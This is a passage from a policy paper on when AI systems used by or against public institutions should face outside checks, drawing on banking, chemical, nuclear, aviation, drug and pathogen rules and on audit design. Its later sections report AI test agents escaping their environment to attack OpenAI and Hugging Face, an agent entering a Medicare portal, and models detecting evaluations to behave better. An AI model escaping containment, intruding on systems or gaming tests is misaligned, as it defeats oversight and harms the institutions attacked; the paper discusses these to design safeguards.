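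Defenders of the 2018 law answer that Congress had left the Federal Reserve free to impose strict standards on a bank of this size. They also doubt that the old rules would have saved it. In two days, depositors withdrew or asked to withdraw more than four-fifths of its deposits, which no ordinary reserve of cash would have covered. The Federal Reserve's stress tests of the time assumed a recession with falling interest rates, in which the bank's bonds would have gained value. Supervisors had already found serious weaknesses at the bank but had not forced it to correct them quickly.

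The defenders are probably right that the old rules would not have stopped the run once it began. The shortfall better supports the other side, because a failed test in December would have given supervisors a clear reason to intervene three months earlier. For AI, the stress tests are more worrying. A lower threshold would have put more banks through tests for the wrong danger, just as an evaluator could test claims software for hacking skill but not check whether the agency can work without it.

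### MetLife and designation by judgement

Size limits and scores work poorly for nonbank companies, because insurers and investment firms can pose different kinds of risk. The Dodd–Frank Act therefore created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary. The council can place a financial company under the Federal Reserve's supervision if it decides the company's distress could threaten the country's financial stability.

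In December 2014 the council designated MetLife, one of the largest American life insurers. MetLife sued, and in March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer cancelled the designation for three reasons. The council had promised in its guidance to consider how vulnerable a company was to distress, but it assumed that MetLife was already in distress and considered only the consequences. It had not properly estimated the losses to other firms if MetLife failed. It had also refused to consider what designation would cost the company.

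The government appealed, then abandoned the appeal in January 2018. By the end of that year the council had also released AIG, GE Capital and Prudential, the three other companies it had designated under this power. The lost case was only part of the reason, since GE Capital had sold most of its lending business and a new administration was less keen on designation. But the ruling showed that a company with good lawyers could defeat a judgement that the regulator had not supported with numbers.

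In its 2019 guidance, the council committed to estimating how likely a company was to fall into distress and to designating it only if the expected benefits justified the expected costs. In November 2023 it dropped both commitments and listed the weaknesses it would examine, such as heavy borrowing, links to other firms and dependence on funding that can disappear quickly. Supporters of the 2023 guidance argue that nobody can estimate the probability of a rare crisis and that a regulator who must try will always act too late. Opponents answer that a company should not face heavy duties because of a disaster that may be extremely unlikely.

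The same argument would arise over an AI supplier, with less evidence on both sides. A regulator could show that 12 agencies would stop paying benefits if the supplier's system failed, but it could not reliably estimate the chance of that failure in the next year. If legislators want designation to depend only on the damage a failure would cause, as the Basel score does, they should write that into the law. Guidance would be less secure, because the regulator can change it by a vote and a court may hold the regulator to commitments in its latest version.

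### Technology suppliers to banks

The EU and the UK have each given financial regulators powers over suppliers that many banks depend on. These rules are newer than the Basel method and are the closest to a law on AI suppliers. A cloud company would score nothing in the Basel method because it is not a bank, yet many banks may stop working if it fails. In October 2025 a major cloud outage affected numerous financial firms, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*.

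Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the European authorities for banking, insurance and securities designated 19 critical suppliers in November 2025, including cloud companies, data centres, network operators and providers of specialised financial technology, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025). The authorities must consider how a large failure would affect financial services, how important the firms that rely on the supplier are, whether those firms use it for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it.

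DORA provides data for these criteria by requiring financial firms to keep registers of their technology contracts. The authorities collected these registers before making their assessments, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). For critical functions, firms must also record important subcontractors, so the registers can reveal shared suppliers. A similar register for public agencies would provide much of the data for the interconnectedness row in the AI supplier's score.

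The designated companies include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*. No specialist AI developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, is on the list, though Google and Microsoft sell AI models through their cloud services. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control regulators have over cloud providers, even where the list includes their EU subsidiaries.

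In the UK the Treasury designates some suppliers as "critical third parties", usually after a recommendation from the financial regulators. The supplier has three months to respond, and the Treasury then has up to three months to decide (Linklaters, *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties*). The law doesn't limit the number of designations (National Law Review, *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*), but the government expects to make few.

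In July 2026, HM Treasury designated the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as the UK's first critical third parties (CTPs). In November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*. None of the nine is mainly an AI developer. Parliament's Treasury Committee had recommended in January that the government designate AI and cloud providers critical to finance. After the first designations, the committee said that the government might need to consider specific AI firms as their use grows, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026).

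A bank that uses a model through Microsoft's or Google's cloud may already have part of its supply chain under supervision. Regulators oversee only the cloud services the Treasury has named, not the whole company. Everyone notices when a fault in the cloud service stops the bank's software, but a faulty model can keep running and lead the bank to refuse sound loans for weeks without anyone noticing.

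Designating a supplier as a critical third party does not amount to approving it. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* states that designation differs from authorisation and that oversight covers only the resilience of services to financial firms. A minister's letter, published in Beyond The Vote's *Correspondence from Economic Secretary to the Treasury on Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026), adds that designation implies no judgement on a service's quality, security or reliability. A supplier may sell to any number of banks before it is designated. Parliament created the UK's designation power in 2023, and the first designations came three years later.

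### What AI legislators could borrow

The register of contracts applies best to AI, because it doesn't require a theory of how AI fails. The Basel Committee's practice of publishing the sample totals is also worth copying, because it lets a bank calculate its own score and see what would change it. A supplier's duties could also increase in steps as agencies depend more on it.

The numbers used to score banks cannot be carried over to AI systems, and weighting five categories of AI risk at 20 per cent each today would be guesswork. Banks have long reported their loans and debts in standard forms, and regulators can look back at the 1930s, 2008 and 2023 to see how a failing bank affects others. Hacker and colleagues make the related point that financial markets operate within fairly well-defined limits of capital and regulation, whereas AI systems are more opaque and can feed back on themselves.

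The banking rules are not reliable, even with good data and long experience. Credit Suisse was on the list of systemically important banks and held the extra capital this required, but capital absorbs losses and does much less to stop a run. After customers withdrew their money, the Swiss authorities had to arrange the bank's sale to UBS in March 2023.

Still, extra capital helps against losses from any cause, including causes that no examiner foresaw. The nearest equivalent in a public agency is staff who can do the work by hand. The agency that could decide only 4,000 of its 10,000 weekly claims without AI would have a backlog of 72,000 after 12 weeks. If a rule required it to keep enough trained staff to decide 9,000 a week, the backlog would be 12,000, whether the system had failed because of a hacker, a bankrupt supplier or a bad update. The agency would have to pay those staff even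 when the software worked, and a finance ministry looking for savings would be tempted to cut them first.

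## Thresholds for chemicals, nuclear material, aircraft, medicines and dangerous pathogens

Regulators of other dangerous technologies also decide in advance what needs an outside check. They set thresholds by tonnes of a chemical, kilograms of plutonium, aircraft failures per flight hour or the number of people exposed to a new drug, and in pathogen research by what an experiment is likely to produce. AI legislators can borrow from these rules only where AI resembles the older technology. For a rule to transfer, there should be something to count, a record of past failures, a mechanism that stays the same between inspection and use, and a boundary within which an inspector can look.

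### Chemical sites and the addition rule

In 1976 a chemical plant near Seveso, in northern Italy, released a cloud containing dioxin over the surrounding towns. The EU's law on major industrial accidents is named after the town. The current version, *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), known as Seveso III, sets two thresholds in tonnes for most of the substances it lists. The operator of a site that reaches the lower threshold must notify the authorities and have a policy for preventing accidents. At the higher threshold, the operator must also write a safety report and emergency plans, and inspectors normally visit every year instead of every three years.

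The values depend on how dangerous the substance is. The lower cut-off is 2,500 tonnes for petrol but 300 kilograms for phosgene, a poison gas used in the First World War. An operator must count the largest amount likely to be on the site at any one time, so emptying the tanks before an inspection does not reduce the amount counted.

A site may hold several substances, each just below its cut-off. Seveso III therefore adds up the fractions:

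q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + … ≥ 1

Here q is the amount of each substance and Q is its cut-off. A site with 6 tonnes of chlorine (lower cut-off 10) and 25 tonnes of ammonia (lower cut-off 50) has a sum of 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, so the directive covers it even though neither gas alone reaches its cut-off. With the higher cut-offs of 25 and 200 tonnes, the sum is 0.24 + 0.125 = 0.365, so the site stays in the lower tier.

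Operators do this sum separately for health dangers, physical dangers such as fire, and environmental dangers. A site with 180 kilograms of phosgene and 25 tonnes of propane scores 0.6 for health and 0.5 for fire, so the directive does not cover it, even though a propane fire could burst the phosgene tank. Operators may also ignore a substance if they hold no more than 2 per cent of its cut-off and store it where it could not start a major accident elsewhere on the site.

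Regulators have changed thresholds after accidents. In September 2001, a store of rejected ammonium nitrate exploded at a factory in Toulouse and killed 31 people. The EU then set a separate threshold of 10 tonnes for such "off-spec" material, compared with 1,250 tonnes for ordinary fertiliser grade. But the earlier directive had already covered the factory. The failure was in the factory's safety studies, which had not planned for an explosion in that warehouse.

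An addition rule would be useful for an agency that divides its work among several AI products. Suppose a law requires a check when software makes 100,000 benefit decisions or 5,000 appeal decisions a month. An agency uses one product for 60,000 benefit decisions and another for 2,500 appeals. These are 0.6 and 0.5 of their thresholds, which add up to 1.1, so the agency would need a check. If the law counted each product separately, neither would require one. The sum is only approximate because it doesn't account for whether the products run on the same model and would fail together.

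The rule's effect also depends on the area it covers. Seveso III applies it to an "establishment", which LawPlayer's copy of the directive defines as the whole location under one operator's control. A company with 9 tonnes of chlorine at each of 12 distant sites has 108 tonnes in all, yet no site reaches the cut-off. Counting each site separately is reasonable for chlorine, since a leak at one site cannot poison people near another. But a faulty AI update can reach 12 agencies in the same minute, so an AI law would have to add up a model's uses across all its customers.

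Adding works less well for a flood of lawsuits written with competing chatbots, because no single operator controls them all.

### Nuclear material and the frequency of inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Its safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". For plutonium this is 8 kilograms. The IAEA uses this amount together with an estimate of how long a country would need to turn the material into weapon parts, assuming it has already built and tested everything else.

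| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon parts | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | The same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

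Cochran (2005) gives the detection goals in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* and notes that the agency may allow more time for detection in countries where it has found no sign of undeclared material. An advisory group proposed the original figures in 1977 as provisional guidelines. The agency still uses the 8-kilogram figure.

Many specialists think that figure is too high. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against reading it as the minimum needed for a bomb, and notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms. Cochran cites an earlier proposal by the environmental group NRDC to cut the values for weapon-usable material to about an eighth. But the figure determines how often inspectors must visit, and Moore estimates that halving it for plutonium would require about twice as many inspections. The agency is short of money, so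 its member states treat any change as a political question.

The figure also has to be larger than the measurement error. Cochran estimates that a small plant processing 80 tonnes of used fuel a year handles about 800 kilograms of plutonium and cannot account for 0.5 to 1 per cent of it, which is 4 to 8 kilograms, or up to one significant quantity. A plant ten times as large could lose track of 40 to 80 kilograms a year, so its operator could divert enough plutonium for a bomb and the loss would look like ordinary measurement error.

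Inspectors can measure only the material they can reach. The discovery of undeclared material at undeclared sites showed the limits of counting only at declared ones, so in the 1990s the agency began to examine each country's nuclear activities as a whole. In Iran, inspectors visited nuclear sites almost daily before Israel and the United States attacked them in June 2025, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). In November 2026 they still could not verify 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile of near-weapons grade* reports that this uranium is enriched to up to 60 per cent, so it contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

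The detection goal for such material is one month, and 17 months have passed. Iran has also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan that the agency has never inspected and cannot locate, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026)). A different cut-off would have changed nothing, because the stockpile is far above any proposed figure.

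An inspector can in principle detect a theft of plutonium because the owner is left with less of it. AI has no close equivalent of this check because a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place.

The link between amount, time and inspection is more useful. A payment system may stop working within a day and a benefits agency within a month, so the payment system needs far closer monitoring. Cochran thinks the one-month goal is longer than a country would need to make the parts, and too short for diplomats to stop it. The same concern applies to payment systems and benefits agencies, because detection helps only if somebody has time to act. A benefits agency that needs 12 weeks to install replacement software would gain little from learning of a serious fault on the first day, unless its staff could decide enough claims in the meantime.

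The IAEA glossary also lists ways to deceive inspectors. A country can borrow material from another facility during an inspection to replace what it has taken. An agency could similarly bring in experienced staff from another office on the day it switches off its AI system. Testing all the offices on the same day would make that much harder.

### Aircraft and the probability of disaster

Aviation regulators limit how often a failure may happen. According to Levy and Perl, a safety-critical function such as flight control may have a failure probability of no more than 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, per working hour.

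The one-in-a-billion figure comes from accident records and a rough assumption. Historically, serious accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them, or one in 10 million hours. Regulators then assumed, arbitrarily, that an airliner has about 100 possible system failures that could destroy it. Dividing the one in 10 million equally among them limits each failure to one in a billion flight hours. Regulators allow milder failures to happen more often. The limit is about once in 10 million hours for a failure that could seriously injure a few people, and about once in 100,000 hours for one that mainly adds to the crew's workload.

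Nobody can test for such a rate directly. An aircraft would have to fly for 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years, without the failure before a tester could be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below one in a billion per hour. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts. If a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours, two sensors that fail independently will both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

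The Boeing 737 MAX passed this process, and then two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. Boeing had classed an unwanted activation of MCAS as less than catastrophic because it assumed pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. This classification allowed MCAS to rely on one sensor. In the crashes, the crews faced several alarms at once, and the software kept reactivating.

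The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, and some of the FAA officials who needed to know about the change were unaware of it. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if the fault wasn't fixed. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

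The FAA has practical reasons to delegate. Its acting head told Congress in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Company engineers also know the aircraft best. But an outsider with no stake in the answer might have questioned the assumption about pilots.

Companies that sell AI systems to public agencies could rely on a similar assumption, that officials will notice wrong decisions. A software failure would then look minor, and the checks could be light. An examiner should test the assumption with ordinary staff on a busy day, not with the company's own experts.

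Levy and Perl defend aviation as a model for AI because it shows that regulators can set and verify numerical limits for very complex systems. They report that no commercial crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified under the main aviation standard, DO-178. That record excludes crashes like those of the 737 MAX, where the MCAS software did what its designers had specified but the specification was wrong. Software that processes claims could likewise follow its instructions perfectly and still stop payments to thousands of people because the instructions were badly written.

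Numerical limits would also be difficult to verify for an institution. Suppose a law allows claims software to put an agency out of action no more than once in 100 years. An examiner would need about 300 years of operation without such a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the software met the limit. If all 27 EU countries used the same software, that would take about 11 years, and the supplier would have changed the model many times by then. Engineers cannot calculate the rate from the model's parts either, because nobody has failure rates for the parts of a language model. Levy and Perl cite a finding that small changes in the form of a request made leading models switch between refusing and complying 5 to 20 per cent of the time.

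In their statistical method, an examiner feeds the system many slightly altered inputs and estimates how often its answer becomes wrong. In a comparison on small aviation networks, the method came within 1 per cent of the exact result and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. They accept that its main statistical assumption does not hold everywhere. The method also estimates only wrong decisions, not the chance that an agency stops working.

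### Medicines and step-by-step exposure

A new medicine reaches people in stages. In the United States, phase 1 trials usually involve 20 to 100 volunteers, phase 2 up to several hundred patients, and phase 3 between 300 and 3,000. The company needs acceptable results from each phase before it starts the next, and approval from the Food and Drug Administration before it sells the drug. Congress strengthened these rules in 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States.

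The size of each clinical trial phase is a compromise between cost, the danger to volunteers and the need to detect side effects. A side effect that occurs in one patient in 20,000 has only about a 14 per cent chance of appearing in a trial of 3,000.

Common harms can be just as hard to find. Regulators approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004, after millions of people had taken it. A long trial had found about 1.5 heart attacks, strokes and similar events a year per 100 patients on the drug, compared with 0.8 per 100 on a placebo. People the patients' age often have heart attacks anyway, so a doctor who saw one had no particular reason to suspect the drug. Errors by AI systems could be similarly hard to distinguish from an agency's ordinary mistakes.

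Even the first stage can be too fast. In London in 2006, doctors gave six healthy men a new antibody, TGN1412, within minutes of one another. All six suffered organ failure but survived, although the dose was one five-hundredth of an amount that had seemed safe in animals. If the doctors had waited a day after the first injection, they would have harmed only one man. European regulators now recommend such gaps. For the same reason, a government that planned to start new software in 20 offices on the same day could start with one office.

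Staged release of AI borrows from this approach, but drugs differ from AI systems. A tablet on sale has the same ingredients as the tablets in the trial, and a manufacturer that changes the molecule must usually start the trials again, whereas a developer can change a model every few weeks. Harm from a drug also falls mostly on the people who take it, while people using chatbots can overload a court that has never used one.

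Antibiotics are a closer comparison. They may work well for 3,000 patients in a trial and then lose their effect when millions take them, because bacteria become resistant. Phased trials are not designed to measure this collective harm, so public health agencies monitor resistance separately. Court filings would also need separate monitoring.

### Pathogen research and foreseeable harm

Some experiments could make a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease. No laboratory can measure that danger before doing the work, so US policy has relied on what experts expect. A 2017 framework required a special review if scientists "reasonably anticipated" that a project would create a more dangerous pathogen with pandemic potential, but few projects went through it. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the framework for not explaining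 what "reasonably anticipated" meant.

In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy with two categories. Category 1 covered work on listed agents whose results somebody could misuse to cause serious harm. Category 2, which required a higher level of government review, covered work "reasonably anticipated" to make a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous. The policy defined a reasonably anticipated outcome as one that experts would expect with a non-trivial likelihood. The experts did not have to be confident, but highly unlikely outcomes did not count.

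A pathogen could fall into Category 2 if it might seriously threaten public health, national security or "the capacity of health systems to function". The last criterion is unusually close to the working definition of destabilisation, because it concerns whether hospitals can do their work and sets no minimum number of deaths. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk has no comparable criterion.

The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. His order also suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the new policy was ready, and ended it for such work in China, Iran and other countries with weak oversight. The order's definition covered research that "could" have significant consequences for society, which is a looser test than whether experts reasonably anticipate an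 outcome. Officials had not published a replacement when the deadline passed in early September 2025, so the funding suspension continued without the detailed rules that were supposed to determine which projects it covered.

A test based on foreseeable consequences can cover dangers that nobody knows how to measure. It would let a regulator examine a tool for filing lawsuits because experts expected it to overwhelm the courts, even if the tool used little compute and had no customers yet. But experts may disagree. In pathogen research, the first person to judge a project is usually the scientist who wants to do it, and AI developers would have the same conflict of interest. People judging AI tools would also have less evidence than virologists, who can draw on decades of laboratory work, because very few people have studied how much extra work a court can absorb.

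### Whether the comparisons hold

| Regime | Something to count | Record of failures | Stable mechanism | Boundary to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical sites | Tonnes | Many accidents | Yes | The site |
| Nuclear material | Kilograms | A few known cases of cheating | Yes | Declared sites, if the country allows access |
| Aircraft | Failures per flight hour | Many investigated accidents | Mostly, until the design changes | The type of aircraft |
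| Medicines | People exposed | Many trials and withdrawals | Yes | The trial |
| Pathogen research | Nothing simple | Few, and some disputed | No, because pathogens evolve | The laboratory |
| AI inside an institution | Decisions, and staff able to take over | Few | No, because suppliers update models | The institution |
| AI used against an institution | Sometimes filings or attempted intrusions | A growing number | No | Usually none |

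The last two rows explain much of the disagreement about analogies, because supporters and critics often have different dangers in mind. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield defends the nuclear comparison with the most advanced models in mind, which need huge data centres and scarce chips for training. He points out that only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in making those chips. By comparison, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member countries control nuclear exports, also lists "dual-use" goods, which have both nuclear and other uses, and each of these has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

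Critics of earlier proposals for an AI agency modelled on the IAEA objected that countries do not agree about the danger of AI as they did about that of nuclear technology in 1957, that software is intangible, and that the IAEA has failed. Belfield replies that tests of new models will supply evidence about the danger, that training is physical even if the finished model is not, and that the IAEA is a success according to most assessments. He concedes that his proposals would be much less compelling if developers learned to train powerful models with far less computing power or across scattered sites.

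His reply about training is convincing for systems that could help a small group seize power. It does little to protect courts, because models that people have already trained and copied can overwhelm them. The IAEA's difficulty in Iran weakens his reply about the agency's success, although that difficulty began with a war. A national regulator has an advantage over the agency's inspectors because it can fine a company or close its office, while they depend on a government to let them in.

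In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues reject the comparison with aviation. They argue that aviation has historical data and known ways of failing, while advanced AI is new, opaque and may fail unpredictably. They still borrow from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, because these control access to materials without requiring anyone to calculate the probability of disaster. Levy and Perl, who defend the aviation model, leave deliberate attacks out of their calculation. Both views could be right, since a ministry can measure how often its claims software makes mistakes but has no comparable record for an agent trying to break into its computers.

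Bommasani and colleagues accept comparisons with other industries as evidence for AI policy, since the science of evaluating AI is immature. They also recommend that legislators be ready to change what a threshold measures as well as its value. The IAEA did something similar when it began to look beyond declared nuclear material.

Some design features of these regimes would work for AI, although their cut-off values would not. With two tiers, as in Seveso III, a small agency would register its software and write a fallback plan, while a national agency would need an outside check. An addition rule would stop an agency or developer from staying below the threshold by dividing a system into several products. Exposing people to a system in stages would limit the damage from faults that appear early, provided each new version went through the stages again.

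The fourth is scrutiny that rises with severity. Aviation regulators demand more evidence for a failure that could destroy the aircraft than for one that makes the pilots work harder. An AI law could likewise base scrutiny on how much harm would follow if an institution could no longer perform a particular function. Software that handles a tenth of a country's payments might need an outside check, because a failure could do serious damage within a day. Registration might be enough for software that handles a tenth of its fishing licences, since most anglers can wait a month for a licence.

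## When the check must happen and what independent verification involves

Legislators who want a check before deployment have to decide when deployment begins. Developers usually spend months testing a new AI system, letting their own staff use it, and offering it to selected customers before they release it to the public. After that, they may publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone can run a copy. Developers and customers then keep modifying the system. It could harm an institution at any of these stages, but most laws impose their main duties at only one or two of them.

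### When deployment begins

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count. California's SB 53 uses almost the same definition. The EU's AI Act instead uses two terms. A developer places a model or system "on the market" by first supplying it commercially in the EU. Somebody puts a system "into service" by supplying it for first use or by starting to use their own system.

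| Stage | FRONTIER Act bill | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Testing inside the company | Not deployment, though verifiers of the largest developers must consider the risks of internal use | Exempt, unless the test takes place in real-world conditions |
| The developer's own use | Not deployment, but large developers must send the government a summary of the risks, normally every three months | Counts for systems; mostly does not count for models |
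| Limited access | Deployment, unless the main purpose is development or evaluation | Usually counts, if the supply is commercial |
| Public release | Deployment | Counts |
| Release of weights | Requires a new public report if the change calls for a new risk assessment | Counts |
| Later modification | The same | A substantial change to a high-risk system requires a new assessment |

Developers could exploit some of these rules. Under the American bill, a company could let 200 agencies use a new system for a year and call this an evaluation. The bill also lets a developer postpone its public report on a model it supplies confidentially for security reasons, if it sends the report to the Under Secretary of Commerce. Exclusive access makes it easier for a small group to seize power, so confidential supply to a government deserves particular scrutiny from people outside that government.

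The AI Act suits institutions better in two respects. It does not exempt tests in real-world conditions, so an agency running a live trial in 20 offices could not escape the rules by calling it research. It also covers a ministry that builds claims software only for its own use. But the duties for such systems have been postponed to December 2027, and in most high-risk areas, including public benefits and courts, the company or agency that built the system also assesses it.

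A law about institutions could use a simpler definition, in which deployment begins when a system can first act on people, computers or records outside a closed test. Under this definition, OpenAI had already deployed the research agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal, because the company had given it internet access. The ministry with its own claims software would deploy it on the day the software decided its first real claim. The definition would also cover thousands of harmless internal agents that look things up online. To limit the number of checks, a checker could approve a whole class of agents that share the same model and permissions.

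### What a check at release would have missed

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents it had not released to the public. The agents broke out of the test and attacked OpenAI's own systems and Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data shared by developers, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Later reports also showed the attack was larger and more severe than the first accounts suggested.

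No customer was using these agents, so a law that required a check only before public release would not yet have applied. Even the broader definition of deployment would not have covered them, because OpenAI meant the test to be closed. A law could not sensibly forbid developers to test a system until somebody has checked it, since testing is a large part of the check. The law would need to require a separate, earlier inspection of the test environment, much as a safety officer inspects a laboratory before anyone brings in a virus. The inspector would try to get out of the test environment and confirm that staff could notice an escape and stop it.

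The intrusion quickly became part of the case for legislation. Sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, and one of them, Erin Houchin, said that an advanced system had just broken out of its developer's testing environment and that such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

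The bill would require developers to report a "loss of control" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has happened. After documenting the Medicare breach, OpenAI took at least four weeks to tell the Australian agency. If the bill had been law and the breach had counted as a loss of control, OpenAI would have had three days to report it, but to the US Department of Commerce. The bill does not require developers to tell the institution whose computers their agent entered, and it would not have required an inspection of the test environment.

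TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu* reports that in the autumn, scientists from 34 countries called for the most advanced models to start out in complete isolation from outside networks and under independent supervision. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, did not sign. He argued that the recent incidents came mainly from engineering mistakes and were not signs of an existential threat. If he is right, the case for inspecting test environments is stronger, because an inspector can find engineering mistakes.

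### Who chooses, pays and dismisses the checker

A checker is independent if the developer cannot influence its findings. A developer that selects the checker can pick one known to be lenient, and a developer that pays the checker or can dismiss it can threaten to end the contract. A checker may depend on the developer in only some of these ways, as when a regulator chooses the checker but the developer pays it.

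The FRONTIER Act would let the largest developers choose their independent verification organisation from those the government has licensed. The verifier would have to disclose its funding sources and show that it is independent of the AI industry. The bill would also require an annual audit, in which the auditor and developer could have no financial interest in each other and payment could not depend on the result. The bill sets no limit on developers dismissing a verifier whose findings they dislike, although regulators could add one when they write the detailed rules.

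*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends standard contract terms, so that companies cannot shop around for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction. It also recommends urgently exploring other ways of paying auditors. Miles Brundage, the lead author, works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which supports mandatory audits. Several co-authors work for organisations that evaluate models, so they would benefit if audits became mandatory, but they also know from experience where the present arrangements fail.

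When a public agency uses the system, the checker needs to be independent of the agency too. A minister who has promised savings from new claims software wants it to pass, and the officials who chose it may too. An audit office that answers to the legislature would be a better checker than a consultancy that the ministry hires.

### What the checker may see

A checker with black-box access can only ask a model questions through its public interface and read its answers, as any customer could. White-box access lets the checker examine the model's internal calculations. Company records and staff can reveal things that no test of the model would, such as whether managers ignored a warning before release.

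Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for deceptive behaviour, argues that outside evaluators need white-box access because a model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in use. Evaluators can check whether the model's written reasoning mentions a possible test, but if it doesn't, they may have to look for signs of detection in the model's internal calculations. For claims software, the records may be more useful than either. An examiner who reads the supplier's fault reports could learn in an afternoon that the software has already failed twice in another country.

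Developers object that deep access exposes their secrets. The FRONTIER Act bill would let them require auditors to work on the premises and restrict copying and note-taking. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) says evaluators need secrecy too, because their independence and results are hard to trust without it. A developer that can read the evaluator's questions in advance can train its model to answer them.

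Access to staff is useful only if they feel able to talk. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (October 2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were actually dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. A law could prevent such disputes by stating what employees may tell an appointed checker.

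### Four levels of assurance

An audit can take three weeks or several years, and a reader needs to know which kind the word "audited" refers to. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | Time | Access | What it can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through its interface, with safeguards on and off; a few company documents | Abilities that only skilled testers can bring out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
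| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Part of the model's internals, safety documents, samples of training records, staff interviews | Undisclosed systems; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, records and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also the hardware and buildings, with several separate audit teams | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

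The paper acknowledges that the cost estimates are rough. It recommends AAL-1 for advanced AI in general and, soon, AAL-2 for the leading developers. In January 2026 it predicted that AAL-2 would become feasible by the middle of that year and AAL-3 perhaps in early 2027, if developers and funders invested heavily. AAL-4 draws on arms control and would suit a treaty whose parties expect each other to cheat.

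An AAL-1 auditor largely takes the company's word for anything outside the system under test, and so would probably not have found the weaknesses behind the Hugging Face intrusion. An AAL-2 auditor studies past incidents and compares written policies with what staff do. That auditor might have found the weaknesses, but only by choosing to examine that test environment.

The levels describe confidence in what an auditor concludes about a developer. An AAL-4 audit could rule out almost any deception by the company and still not reveal that a payment system's backups had stopped working. The paper calls this kind of mistake, judging the whole from one part, an "abstraction error". It lists four kinds of risk for auditors to cover: misuse, unintended behaviour, poor information security, and social effects that emerge from use. Its examples of social effects, addiction to AI and self-harm, are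 harms to users, so a regulator concerned with courts and agencies would have to add harms to those institutions.

### Audit duties in law and in draft

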